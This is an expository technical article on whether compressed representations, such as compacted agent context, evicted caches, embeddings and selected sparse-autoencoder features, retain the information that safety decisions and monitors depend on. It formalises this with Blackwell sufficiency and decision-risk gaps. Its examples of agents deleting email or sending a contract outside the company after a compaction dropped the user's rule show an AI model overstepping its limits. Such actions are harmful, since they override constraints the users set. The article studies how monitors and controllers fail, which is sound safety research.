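# Whether compressed model representations retain the information needed for safety-relevant decisions

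## Compressed representations and the decisions made from them

A compressed representation is a smaller substitute for a full input or internal state, such as a summary of a long conversation or a few hundred numbers that represent a document. AI systems routinely act on these representations because the full material is too long or would take too much compute to process at every step.

For example, a user might ask an email assistant to suggest messages to delete from an inbox, but to delete nothing without approval. As the conversation grows, the software that runs the assistant replaces it with a summary that records the task (clean up the inbox) but omits the rule about approval. When the user types "continue", the assistant has a goal, a tool that deletes email and no instruction to get approval before using it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, built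 an experiment around this situation after a user reported a similar incident.

The summary in this case may be entirely accurate, cover nearly everything that happened, and be sufficient for finishing the job. It is inadequate only for deciding whether to delete now or wait, because it omits the one fact that decision depends on.

### Models, context windows and agents

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words, and produces another sequence of tokens. Each layer of the model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Researchers study activations to find out what information about a request is available inside the model before it answers.

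The context is the text that the model receives for one call, and the context window is the maximum number of tokens it can contain. The model keeps no memory from one call to the next, so a token outside the window is "invisible to the model" (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). The window must hold the operator's fixed instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, material fetched from storage, the conversation history, and the reply. As the conversation continues, its history takes up more of this fixed space. The usable limit is often lower than the official one because the quality of a model's reasoning falls as its input gets longer. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) discusses this effect, which is commonly called context rot.

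An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists creating files, acting on the web and delegating to other agents among an agent's possible actions. An agent runs in a loop. The surrounding software, called the scaffold or harness, sends the context to a language model, which returns either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as reading a file or running a command. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the history and calls the model again, until the model replies without a tool request. One user message can trigger dozens of these rounds, so the history can outgrow the model's context window.

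### What gets compressed, and who decides from the remainder

**Summaries.** Context compaction means replacing an agent's earlier conversation with a shorter version that fits the context window. Most scaffolds trigger it when the context is 90 to 95 percent full, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), and most have the model doing the task write the summary. A cheaper model can write it instead, in which case one model selects what to keep and another acts on the summary. Some scaffolds use a milder variant that clears the output of old tool calls and leaves a placeholder. Anthropic's developer page *Compaction overview* describes another, which keeps the last few turns word for word and summarizes only the older ones. It advises developers to write their own summarization prompt "when the default summary drops something a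 later turn needs".

The agent usually still has the full transcript on disk, but summarizing it afresh at every query would be expensive and slow. Tirmazi and colleagues work through a session with 800,000 tokens of history, from which the agent would derive a new 100,000-token summary each time. At the prices of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, each summary costs $13 and takes about 26 minutes to generate. Deployed agents therefore carry the compacted context forward and build the next summary from it. A rule that is lost at the first compaction does not return at the second unless the user repeats it or the agent happens to read it again somewhere. Much of what a coding agent loses also exists outside the context. Salle and colleagues point out that the agent can recover its progress by re-reading its own files, whereas a rule that the user gave in conversation may have existed only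 in the context.

A compacted state may not be readable by people. OpenAI returns an encrypted item to the developer that carries forward earlier state and reasoning, and describes this item as opaque and not meant for people to interpret.

A language model stores two vectors, a key and a value, for each token at each layer so that it does not have to recompute them for every new token. This key-value cache takes up a lot of memory in long sessions, so eviction methods shrink it by dropping the entries of tokens that a scoring rule rates as unimportant. The same model then makes its decisions without those entries. Anyone who reads the transcript still sees the complete conversation, with no sign of what the model has lost. Evicting an instruction may also leave traces of it, unlike deleting it from the text, because the model computed the entries of later tokens while the instruction's entries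 were still in the cache.

An embedding is a single fixed-length vector that represents a whole text. A model is trained to compute it so that texts with related meanings get nearby vectors. A one-line instruction and a ten-page contract get vectors of the same length, so the exact wording, including an exception or a "not", may have little effect on the vector. The component that uses an embedding is usually much simpler than a language model. A search component ranks stored passages by their closeness to a query and passes the top few to the language model, while a filter flags a message whose vector is near those of known abusive messages. If the search component does not return the passage containing a company's policy, the language model works without that policy, even though the document is in the database.

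**Selected internal features.** A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to reconstruct an activation from a few active features in a large dictionary. A developer can select some of these features and have a small program, called a controller, choose the model's next move from them alone. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (Li and Shen, 2026) studies such controllers, some of which receive as few as two on/off indicators. The autoencoder reproduces the activation imperfectly, the selection discards all but a few features, and the on/off coding discards how strongly those few were active. The controller picks a strategy from what remains, but the language model writes the response from a fuller input, so the reply can be fluent and competent even when the choice of strategy was badly informed.

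**Text descriptions of activations.** A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models, one that turns an activation into text and another that rebuilds the activation from that text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts it with the sparse autoencoder, which uses a learned dictionary whose components have to be interpreted afterwards. An NLA uses ordinary English instead. Someone who reads only the description misses whatever it leaves out. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) notes that researchers have tried these descriptions in model auditing, so the reader is often an auditor, who must decide whether the description gives grounds for concern about the model.

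### Decisions where safety is at stake

A decision is safety-relevant when choosing the wrong option can cause harm that another option would have avoided. Most of the research covers three such decisions. A model can respond to a request by assisting, asking for missing information, or refusing. A monitor can flag a conversation or an activation for review, or let it pass. An agent can take an action that is hard to undo, or wait for approval.

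A controller can err by helping when it should not or by refusing when it should help. Li and Shen describe a policy under which a model should help if it has verified the user's authorization and should ask when the evidence is missing. If the controller receives identical input in the two situations, it has to treat them alike. Refusing both would avoid unauthorized help but would also deny help to people who are entitled to it. A monitor that flags everything has the same defect. Caution cannot replace the information needed to tell the cases apart.

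Much of this information takes the form of a standing constraint, a rule on how a task may be done that stays in force over later turns. Wang and colleagues call it a side constraint and observe that removing it leaves the goal of the task intact. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, prefers "governance constraint" and has organizational policies chiefly in mind. In Chen's leading example a company's assistant has a rule never to send email outside the company's domain. It declines to forward a contract draft to an outside lawyer, works on for a few thousand tokens, goes through a compaction that drops the rule, and sends the draft when the user asks again. Both the model and the request are the same as before. (Plenty of standing constraints have little to do with safety, such as a preference for short answers. The tests apply to these too, which is worth remembering when a study reports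 one average over all kinds of rule.)

The information a decision depends on can be a very small part of the input. In the inbox experiment, the user wrote "don't act until I tell you to", and the software compacted the history once it had passed 100,000 tokens. Those seven words were roughly one ten-thousandth of the history. A summarizer with a tight length limit could easily drop them because they are old, do not describe progress, and are not needed to make sense of the next step. Chen argues that engineers have tuned compaction for task continuity, and a rule that restrains the task does not contribute to that. Tirmazi and colleagues stress that the agent commits to its compacted context before the next query arrives, so the summarizer has to select details before it is known which ones a later decision will depend on.

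The same disproportion occurs inside a model. Whether a request is authorized may only slightly affect an activation that also reflects the topic, language, tone and position in the text. A method that keeps the largest sources of variation can discard that slight difference and still reproduce nearly all of the activation.

### Similarity to the original and performance on a decision

Researchers test compressed representations in two broad ways. The first is to measure how closely the compressed version, or something rebuilt from it, resembles the original. The most common score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Reconstruction tests also measure similarity. In these, researchers compress an activation, rebuild it, and compare the result with the original. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes how researchers working on natural language autoencoders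 use reconstruction quality to judge whether a description is faithful, and examines what the score can indicate about each claim in the description.

The other family of measures compares how well a system decides when it has only the compressed version with how well it decides when it has the full input. In Chen's measure, a simple example, the same model receives the same prohibited request with the full history and with the compacted one, and the result is the difference in how often the model breaks the rule. For internal features, the decision-maker may be a probe, a small model trained to predict a label from a representation.

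A summary can closely resemble the original but support a particular decision poorly, or the reverse. Two summaries of the inbox session could be identical except that one includes the sentence about approval. Any score that averages over the whole content would rate them almost equally close to the original, but the assistant could learn that it should wait only from the one with that sentence. A third summary could contain just the rule and one line about the task, and it would support this decision well despite bearing little resemblance to the original.

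If the original representation can be rebuilt exactly from the compressed one, every decision that was possible before compression is still possible after it. When the reconstruction is inexact, a similarity score of 0.95 does not show what information was lost, and the decision may depend on that information. Similarity scores are attractive because they need no labels or choice of task, but for the same reason they do not measure whether the information needed for a particular decision was kept.

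A decision test has to name the decision, supply cases and define what counts as an error, and each step can go wrong. If all the test cases are prohibited requests, a system that refuses everything gets a perfect score. If the score measures only whether the agent finished its programming task, an agent that broke a rule along the way may score as well as one that followed it. A good result on one decision does not guarantee a good result on another, because a summary that preserves the ban on outside email may have omitted the spending limit.

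Some tests, such as retention checks, fall between the families. Retention means that a standing constraint is still present in the compacted context, and compliance means that the system's later behaviour obeys it. A retention check is more targeted than a similarity score, because someone has chosen the item to look for with a decision in mind, but it examines only the text, not the system's behaviour. It also requires readable text. If the state is encrypted, as OpenAI's is, an outside tester cannot look for the constraint and has to infer from the system's behaviour whether it was retained.

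### Absent information and unused information

When a system makes a bad decision from a compressed representation, the information it needed may be missing, or the system may have failed to use it. In the email case, the deleted messages don't show whether the summary lost the rule or the model failed to follow it. The second failure can also happen without compression, because language models tend to underuse material in the middle of a long context. Chen therefore separates deletion (the rule is missing) from dilution (the rule is present but underused) by comparing a compacted history with an uncompressed long one and with a summary to which the experimenter has restored the rule.

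The same difficulty is greater for internal features, because nobody can read them directly. A probe may fail to predict the right action because the features lack the needed information, but Li and Shen point out that it may also fail because it is limited to simple rules or was poorly trained. Their formal account separates these losses, which makes it possible to say how much of a failure no better rule could fix.

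Correct behaviour is also ambiguous evidence of whether a rule survived compression. A model may refuse to disclose a customer's identity number because of its training, whether or not the summary kept the company's rule. Tests that rely on universally recognized harms can therefore make a compaction method look safer than it is for local rules, such as a spending limit or a requirement to ask first, which a model can learn only from its context.

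The remedy depends on whether the compression removed the information or the decision-maker failed to use it. If the information is missing, a better controller, more training data or a stricter prompt will not recover it. Either the compression has to change, or the information has to reach the decision-maker another way, for instance from a separate list of rules that the software adds back after each compaction. If the information is present but unused, keeping more of the original may make things worse, because the relevant sentence is then harder to pick out from the surrounding text.

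## When a compressed input is enough for a decision

In the early 1950s, statisticians worked out the conditions under which one source of evidence can replace another. Under their general condition, a compressed input serves every possible decision as well as the original only if it keeps all the information that could affect any of those decisions. The requirement is much weaker for a single stated decision, and a tester can check it by arithmetic when the compressed input has only a few possible values.

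### Processing cannot add information

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much an observation reduces uncertainty about something else. Let U be the full state of affairs, Z a representation of it, and Y the result of processing Z further, for example by rounding its numbers. The data processing inequality then holds:

I(U; Y) ≤ I(U; Z)

No computation on Z alone can restore a fact about U that Z has lost. For example, if a summary omits the rule about approval, a second model rewriting the summary may add a plausible approval rule, but that rule would be a guess.

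The inequality applies to the summary by itself only if the agent has no other source of information about U. An agent that re-reads a file after compaction, or whose software adds the system prompt back, has a second source, so the inequality then applies to the summary and that source together.

Li and Shen prove the counterpart for decisions, that processing Z further into Y can raise the lowest loss that any rule can reach but cannot reduce it. Anyone who holds Z can compute Y and apply the best rule for Y, so every result available from Y is also available from Z. A tester who rounds activations to a few values before analysing them may therefore find a loss that the rounding caused, and the original activations may have been adequate.

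Both results concern the best possible use of the input. A real language model may still answer better from a short summary than from the full history, because the summary makes the information easier to use without adding any.

### Comparing two sources for every decision

Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) compares sources of evidence by what a decision-maker can achieve with them. He used "experiment" for any procedure whose outcome probabilities depend on the state of the world, so a summary or an embedding qualifies. Following Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, he called one experiment more informative than a second if, for every set of available actions, a decision-maker using the first can attain every combination of expected losses across states that is attainable with the second.

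Blackwell related this to a condition defined without reference to decisions. He called experiment A sufficient for experiment B if someone who has A's outcome, and no other information about the state, can turn it into an outcome that has the same probabilities as B's in every state, perhaps by adding random noise. Later authors say in this case that B is a garbling of A. In 1951 Blackwell showed that sufficiency makes A more informative than B, but he could prove the converse only for two possible states. Sherman and Stein extended the converse to experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) removed that restriction.

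A summary made only from a conversation is a garbling of it, meaning that it can lose information but not add any. An ideal reader can therefore make every decision at least as well from the full conversation as from the summary. The summary is equally good for every decision only if it can be used to generate conversations with the right probabilities in every possible state of the world. If a later decision may depend on any detail of the conversation, the reader must be able to reconstruct the conversation exactly from the summary. Two summaries often can't be ranked, because each is better for some decision. This happens, for example, when one keeps a ban on outside email but drops a spending limit, and the other keeps the limit but drops the ban.

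In his 1953 paper, Blackwell also introduced a narrower comparison, which covers only decision problems with a limited number of options. He showed that when there are only two states, every version of the comparison reduces to the rates of two errors, false alarms and misses. For a monitor that has to tell harmful from harmless conversations, one representation is at least as good as another for all purposes if, at every false-alarm rate, its lowest possible miss rate is no higher than the other's.

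We still need to specify the decision when comparing representations, because the one with more mutual information with the state of the world can be the worse choice for a particular decision. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives an example. The world is in state 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. Action *a* has utility 1 in state 1, action *b* has utility 1 in state 2, and all other utilities are 0. The decision-maker can observe either signal A or signal B, each of which has two equally likely values.

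| Signal and value | Chance of state 0 | Chance of state 1 | Chance of state 2 | Best action | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | *a* | 1/2 |
| A = 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | *b* | 1/2 |
| B = 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | *a* | 1/4 |
| B = 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | either | 1/2 |

Signal A yields 1/2 on average and signal B only 3/8, even though B carries about 0.66 bits of information about the state and A about 0.31. Much of B's information is about whether the world is in state 0, where the choice makes no difference. Rauh and colleagues therefore ask how much of the preserved information is relevant to the given decision problem. Anyone who claims that a representation is sufficient normally has to name the decision and the loss.

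### Four risks and three gaps

Li and Shen build their framework on such a named decision. The full state contains the situation, the governing policy and the recorded evidence. The controller picks from a fixed list of response strategies, such as asking, declining and assisting. Each strategy has a loss between 0 and 1 in each state, and risk is the average loss, weighted by how often each state occurs. The framework compares four risks that share the same states, strategies and losses.

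| Risk | The rule that chooses the strategy |
|---|---|
| R(full) | the best rule that sees the full state |
| R(input) | the best rule of any kind that sees only the compressed input |
| R(family) | the best rule within a permitted family, such as linear rules, on the same input |
| R(trained) | the rule that training actually produced |

Each step down the table leaves fewer rules to choose from, so the risk can only stay the same or rise:

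R(full) ≤ R(input) ≤ R(family) ≤ R(trained)

The differences between neighbouring risks are the information gap, the accessibility gap and the fitting gap. They add up to the whole excess loss:

R(trained) − R(full) = information gap + accessibility gap + fitting gap

A representation is decision-sufficient when its information gap is zero. Only changing what the controller sees can close an information gap. A wider family of rules can close an accessibility gap. Research on "usable information" includes a restriction on the family of rules in the measure of information itself. Better training may reduce a fitting gap, though more data does not guarantee a reduction in every run.

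An invented example shows why the split is useful. Suppose a company forbids transfers of customer data across a border. A monitor sees two on/off indicators, one for whether the sender is in Europe and one for whether the recipient is. It should flag a transfer exactly when the indicators differ. The four combinations are equally common, and each wrong decision counts as a loss of 1. The two indicators determine the correct decision in every case, so the information gap is zero. A rule that adds up weighted indicators and flags any total above a threshold can get at most three of the four combinations right, so the accessibility gap for this family of rules is 0.25. If careless training produces the rule "never flag", the monitor is wrong half the time even though its input is sufficient, and the fitting gap is another 0.25.

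The comparison must cover everything the controller receives. If the software also supplies the policy text, an audit of the selected features alone can make the input look worse than it is. Adding the text can reduce the information gap but cannot increase it, because the best rule need not use it.

### Computing the best rule cell by cell

When the compressed input has finitely many possible values, R(input) needs no training at all. States that produce the same value form a cell, and the controller has to treat all of them alike. For each cell, the tester averages the loss of each strategy over the states in it, weighted by how often they occur, and picks the strategy with the lowest average. Nothing chosen for one cell restricts the choice in another, so these separate choices together make up the best possible rule. In symbols, with z running over the input's values and a over the strategies:

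C(z, a) = sum over states of (frequency of the state) × (chance that it produces z) × (loss of a in that state)

R(input) = sum over z of the smallest C(z, a)

The chance in the middle is 0 or 1 when the compression is deterministic. Choosing randomly between strategies cannot lower the average loss, because a mixture's average loss is never lower than that of its best strategy.

Li and Shen illustrate a cell with two requests to SmolLM2, a small language model. The same policy applies to both requests, and the two selected feature indicators are off for both, so the controller cannot distinguish them. The losses come from human ratings of the model's responses.

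| Request | Ask | Decline | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement, accessible meeting and referral | 0.350 | 0.525 | 0.000 |
| Fabricated supporting documents | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
| Average, if equally common | 0.425 | 0.3125 | 0.400 |

A controller with full information assists with the meeting and declines to fabricate documents. Its mean loss is (0 + 0.100)/2 = 0.050. A controller that sees only the indicators and the policy has to choose from one row of average losses, where declining has the lowest loss, 0.3125. The information gap is 0.3125 − 0.050 = 0.2625, all of which comes from refusing someone who was entitled to receive help. Li and Shen chose this pair after looking at their data, to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often such collisions occur. They did find positive information gaps in selected features of three model families.

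The calculation also shows that a sufficient representation can contain very little information. If every state has positive frequency, the information gap is zero exactly when each cell has a strategy that is optimal for all its states. A label with the values "ask", "decline" and "assist" would meet this condition and fit into two bits, although it would reveal almost nothing about the conversation. But to produce that label, the encoder has to compute the decision first. Two features picked from a sparse autoencoder also amount to two bits, but they are not guaranteed to group the states in the same way.

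### Conflicts that no pair of cases reveals

An obvious way to inspect a cell is to take its states two at a time and ask whether one strategy suits both. Li and Shen show that this check can fail, with three states that share one input:

| Loss in each state | Assist | Ask | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| State 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| State 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For example, state 1 could be an ordinary request that deserves help or at least a question, state 2 a dubious request where helping would be wrong, and state 3 an urgent request where delay does more harm than either assisting or declining. Asking causes no loss in states 1 and 2, assisting causes none in states 1 and 3, and declining causes none in states 2 and 3, but no action avoids loss in all three. Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem. The controller's expected loss is the probability that it declines in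 state 1, that it assists in state 2, and that it asks in state 3. These probabilities add up to 1, so the expected loss is at least 1/3 in at least one state.

A minimal conflict is a group of states that share no acceptable strategy but would share one if any single state were removed. Li and Shen prove that, with m strategies available, a minimal conflict contains at most m states. When "acceptable" means optimal, the bound holds because each of the m strategies must be suboptimal for at least one state in the group. Choosing one such state for each strategy gives at most m states that share no optimal strategy, so a larger group cannot be minimal.

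Testers may instead tolerate a small regret, which is the loss beyond that of the best strategy in the same state. Random mixtures of strategies can then become acceptable, and the proof needs Helly's theorem about convex sets. The mixtures of m strategies form a shape of dimension m − 1 (a triangle for three strategies), and the mixtures acceptable in any one state form a convex region inside it. By Helly's theorem, if every m of these regions share a point, all of them do.

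The bound keeps the search manageable when there are few strategies. If the only strategies are ask, decline and assist, a tester needs to check only every pair and triple of states, however many states the cell holds. For 96 states, there are 4,560 pairs and 142,880 triples. With twenty strategies, a conflict could involve twenty states at once, and an exhaustive search would soon become impractical. Checking pairs is enough when every state has a single best strategy and the tolerance is less than half the smallest regret of any second-best strategy.

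It is unknown how common the larger conflicts are in practice. Li and Shen reproduced the three-state pattern in a benchmark built for the purpose. They also searched for the pattern in natural-language data, but the candidate they found disappeared when they repeated the measurement.

Finding a conflict shows which states a new representation has to separate. In the three-state example, one extra bit is enough, since states 1 and 2 can share a value while state 3 gets its own. The new representation also needs to be checked, because it may combine states that the old one kept apart.

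### Average and worst-case regret

The information gap is an average, so it can be small even when the controller always chooses badly in a rare state. Suppose a cell contains a routine request, which makes up 999 of every 1,000 cases, and a dangerous one, which makes up the remaining case. The right choice is to assist with the routine request and decline the dangerous one, and the wrong choice has a regret of 1 in either case. The rule with the lowest average loss always assists, so the dangerous request adds 1/1,000 × 1 = 0.001 to the average. On a scale from 0 to 1, most people would dismiss that as noise. But the controller makes the worst possible choice every time the dangerous request arrives, which is about a thousand times in a million decisions.

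The alternative is to measure worst-case regret. This means choosing the mixture of strategies that minimizes the highest regret across the cell's states, then reporting that regret. Here the mixture is half assisting and half declining, with a worst-case regret of 0.5. Nobody would want to deploy that controller, because it declines half of routine requests and still helps with half of the dangerous ones. The 0.5 is useful as a warning that the cell needs to be split.

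Li and Shen relate the two measures for any group of states that share an input:

(frequency of the rarest state in the group) × (worst-case regret) ≤ average regret ≤ worst-case regret

In the constructed case, the inequality is 0.0005 ≤ 0.001 ≤ 0.5. A low average regret therefore rules out a high worst-case regret only if no state in the group is rare. If every state has positive frequency and the average regret is zero, the worst-case regret is also zero.

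They also prove that the worst-case regret equals the largest information gap that any mix of the same states could produce. For the two SmolLM2 requests, the gap is 0.2625 when both are equally common. If nine in ten requests are legitimate, the best shared choice switches from declining to assisting and the gap falls to 0.07, although the controller then helps with every request for fabricated documents. The gap is largest, at 0.30, when four in seven requests are legitimate, which makes the worst-case regret 0.30 as well.

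An average gap therefore applies to one mix of cases. It is appropriate when the tester knows the mix and all errors are about equally hard to correct. Both conditions may fail for safety-relevant decisions. Someone who discovers that a controller confuses a harmful request with a harmless one can send the harmful one as often as they like, so the frequencies in the test data no longer apply. Worst-case regret over the states in each cell does not depend on frequencies, but it accounts for a dangerous state only if the audit includes that state.

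### When the question comes after the compression

In Li and Shen's framework, the decision is known before anyone judges the input. An agent that compacts its context usually does not know what will come next. Tirmazi and colleagues analyse this situation as a game. The conversation is a set of items, such as error messages, design decisions and instructions, which a "condenser" turns into a message of at most B bits. A query then arrives, and an "interpreter" must answer it from the message alone. When a language model writes the summary, the condenser is the summarizing call and the interpreter is the later call that reads the result.

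Their main theorem relates the required size of the message to one-way communication, a well-studied problem in computer science. Alice holds some data, Bob holds a question about it, and Alice may send Bob a single message without knowing his question. The problem's one-way communication complexity is the length of the shortest message that lets Bob answer within a given error rate. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the smallest workable budget for a compaction equals this length. The proof is brief because a condenser and an interpreter are the same pair of functions as Alice's and Bob's strategies. The theorem is useful because known bounds on communication apply directly to compaction.

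One of their examples concerns an agent that has scanned a code repository and recorded the N outside packages it uses. The user later supplies a list of packages with known security vulnerabilities and asks whether any are in use. Because that list could consist of any single package, a summary that always supports the right answer has to determine the recorded set exactly. If a package name takes m bits and there are far more possible packages than recorded ones, the summary needs on the order of N × m bits, which is no better than keeping the full list. Tolerating a few errors does not help much, because an approximate record must almost never give a false match on any single package to be reliable when checked against a long list.

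A summary can be much shorter if the question is known in advance. If the agent had the vulnerability list before compacting, it would need to keep only one bit, indicating whether any recorded package is on the list. Similarly, a standing constraint takes only a few words to store if the software is set up to preserve it. A summary that has to support any question about the past can be as long as the full record.

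The theorem covers two ways of measuring error, which parallel average and worst-case regret. In one, the conversation and query come from a known probability distribution, and the error is averaged over that distribution. In the other, an adversary picks the hardest conversation and query without seeing what the compaction kept. The budget for the adversarial case is always at least as large as the budget for the average case. The theorem does not cover an adversary who can read the compacted context first and then ask about whatever is missing.

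Tirmazi and colleagues also compare writing a new text with selecting items to keep. They construct a case with n possible items in which a newly written message needs n bits and a selection needs n × log₂ n. With 1,024 possible items, the message needs 1,024 bits and the selection needs 10,240. The selection is larger because it has to include the items themselves, while a new message needs only one bit per item to record whether the item was present. The proof covers only this construction, and how large the difference can be for other queries is an open problem.

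Several assumptions limit these results. The analysis covers one compaction, whereas agents compact repeatedly. Tirmazi and colleagues treat the single case as the most favourable one, since each later compaction starts from an earlier summary and can only discard more. The analysis also assumes that the interpreter sees only the message, so an agent that can re-read its files may do better than the bounds allow. Finally, the bounds don't account for computational limits. The lower bounds still apply to every summarizer, because no reader can extract information that is absent, but an upper bound shows only that some method exists, and a language model may be unable to carry it out.

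One experiment tested the theory on a deployed system, Anthropic's compaction service running Claude Opus 4.8. The context contained 15,000 web addresses, and the compaction prompt said that the summary would be used only to answer whether a given address had been on the list. In three runs, the service produced summaries of about 14 kilobits, and the model then answered 200 such questions with error rates of 0.505, 0.535 and 0.555, where guessing gives 0.5. With the whole list left in the context, the error rate was 0.02, so the compaction caused the failure.

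Some of the error was unavoidable at this size. Fourteen kilobits is less than one bit per address, and at that size even an ideal method would get about a quarter of the answers wrong. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for this task, would get about a third wrong. The rest of the error arose because the model filled the summaries with descriptions of the kinds of address on the list. Tirmazi and colleagues present this as a snapshot of one service on one task. Prose summaries are also not usually used to record exact membership of a long list, so the result is weak evidence about whether the service would keep a short rule.

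### How the result depends on states, options and losses

Whether the information gap is zero depends on the states, strategies and losses chosen for the test, and a poor choice of any of them can make a bad representation look sufficient. The reference point, R(full), uses only what the testers recorded. If they never recorded whether the user was authorized, the "full" state and the compressed input both lack that fact, and the gap between them may be zero.

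The gap depends just as much on the available strategies. For the SmolLM2 pair, removing "assist" from the list shrinks the gap from 0.2625 to 0.0875. With full information, the controller would now ask in one case and decline in the other, for a mean loss of 0.225, while declining both still gives a loss of 0.3125. The gap shrinks because the controller does worse with full information. Its loss with the compressed input is unchanged. Adding a strategy to the original list can also shrink the gap, but by reducing the loss with the compressed input. If some careful response had a loss of 0.05 for both requests, the controller could use it without telling them apart, and the gap would be only 0.025. A tester should therefore report the risks along with the gaps.

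If the loss counts only unsafe assistance, declining is optimal in every state, so even an input with no content is decision-sufficient. Li and Shen avoid this by scoring usefulness along with safety and adherence to policy. But combining these scores requires deciding how much an unhelpful refusal counts relative to a harmful answer, and a different weighting may change which strategy is best in a cell. Because losses run from 0 to 1, all other losses are also scaled relative to the worst harm in the table.

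Testers also have to estimate the losses, usually from a few scored responses. The information gap can never be negative, so if the true gap is zero, noise in the scores can only push the estimate upward. Li and Shen show that if every loss in the table is within r of its true value, the estimated gap is within 2r of the true gap. Under their general formula, with 96 states, three strategies and 95 percent confidence, five independent scores per entry give an r of about 0.97, which is too large to be useful on a scale of 0 to 1. Reducing r to 0.05 would take nearly 1,900 scores per entry, even with an unbiased judge. The formula is conservative and actual errors are probably much smaller, but an exact calculation on a scored table can still leave much uncertainty about future responses.

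The most serious difficulty arises when inputs hardly ever repeat. The numbers in an activation are continuous, so in practice no two states produce exactly the same activation. Each state then forms its own cell, and an unrestricted rule can look up the best strategy for each vector it has seen. R(input) therefore equals R(full), and the information gap on the tested states is zero. Vectors of random noise would also give a gap of zero, provided they were all different. A gap of zero is therefore no evidence about inputs outside the test, which have no entry in the lookup table.

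Rounding the vectors into a few groups puts several states in the same cell again, but part of the resulting gap may come from the rounding. Restricting the controller to simple rules prevents memorization, but the restriction, rather than the input, may then cause a failure. Free-text summaries raise the same problem as activations because two conversations rarely produce identical summaries. The exact calculation is informative mainly for small sets of discrete features. For embeddings, activations and prose, testers have to use approximate scores or measure how well particular readers perform on unseen inputs.

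## Similarity measures for internal representations

Activations rarely repeat exactly, so testers often use a similarity score to judge what a compressed activation has lost. Direct comparisons such as cosine similarity do not work because the original and compressed versions usually have different numbers of entries, and the entries do not correspond. Researchers instead run the same n inputs through both and record the results in two tables, X and Y, with one row per input. The columns of X are the entries of the original activation, and the columns of Y are the entries of the compressed version. Before comparing the tables, they subtract each column's mean so that only differences between inputs count.

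### Three measures and the changes they ignore

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced centered kernel alignment (CKA) as a way to compare neural networks. Its linear form gives a score from 0 to 1:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. Apart from a constant factor, YᵀX contains the covariance of every column of Y with every column of X. The numerator also equals a sum over all pairs of inputs, where each term is the pair's dot product in X multiplied by its dot product in Y. CKA is therefore high when the same pairs of inputs are similar in both representations.

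Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly. It then finds the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the narrower table has no directions left. A common score is the mean of the squared correlations. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the representation.

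The orthogonal Procrustes distance is the difference that remains after one table has been rotated or reflected to fit the other as closely as possible. Its square is

‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖YᵀX‖*

where ‖ ‖* is the sum of a table's singular values. Researchers usually scale both tables to size 1 first, and the squared distance then lies between 0 and 2.

| Change to a representation | CKA | CCA | Procrustes distance |
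|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting it | ignores | ignores | ignores |
| Multiplying everything by one number | ignores | ignores | ignores, if scaled first |
| Stretching some directions more than others | responds | ignores | responds |

Kornblith and colleagues argued that a similarity measure should change when a representation is stretched more in some directions than in others. They proved that a measure unaffected by invertible linear transformations gives the same result for every full-rank representation with at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, so it is useless for wide layers and modest test sets. They also found that networks trained from different random initializations develop similar high-variance directions, so the variance along a direction is informative.

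When two networks differ only in their random starting point, a similarity measure should rate each layer as most similar to its counterpart in the other network. In tests on such pairs, CKA identified the counterparts far better than earlier measures did. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, repeated the test on ten small image classifiers. CKA picked the right layer 96 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for Procrustes distance and 12.5 percent for PWCCA. On networks with the transformer architecture, which language models also use, CKA was right only 35 percent of the time, still the best of the three.

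Ignoring rotation makes sense when the aim is to find out what a representation contains. But a controller trained on the original activations depends on their axes, so it may fail on a rotated copy even though the copy has a CKA of 1 with the original.

### A safety flag with one percent of the variance

A constructed example shows how far a similarity score and a decision can diverge. Suppose an activation varies along two independent directions. One reflects the topic and has variance 99. The other is a safety flag, +1 for authorized requests and −1 for unauthorized ones. Both kinds of request are equally common, so the flag has variance 1. The compressed version can keep only one direction.

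| What it keeps | Variance explained | CKA | Mean squared CCA | Squared Procrustes distance | Accuracy on the flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic only | 99% | 0.99995 | 1 | 0.01 | 50% |
| Flag only | 1% | 0.01 | 1 | 1.8 | 100% |

The first CKA score is 99² / (99 × √(99² + 1²)), and the second is 1 / √(99² + 1²). Dropping the flag removes 1 percent of the variance but lowers the CKA score by only about 0.005 percent, because CKA squares the variances and so weights the two directions 9,801 to 1. CCA gives both versions a perfect score because it doesn't depend on the size of a direction and, in this form, averages only over as many directions as the narrower table has.

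If each wrong decision counts as a loss of 1, the information gap is 0.5 for the topic-only version and zero for the flag-only version. A tester who required a CKA of at least 0.99 would accept the topic-only version, although its decisions are no better than chance, and reject the flag-only version, which is decision-sufficient.

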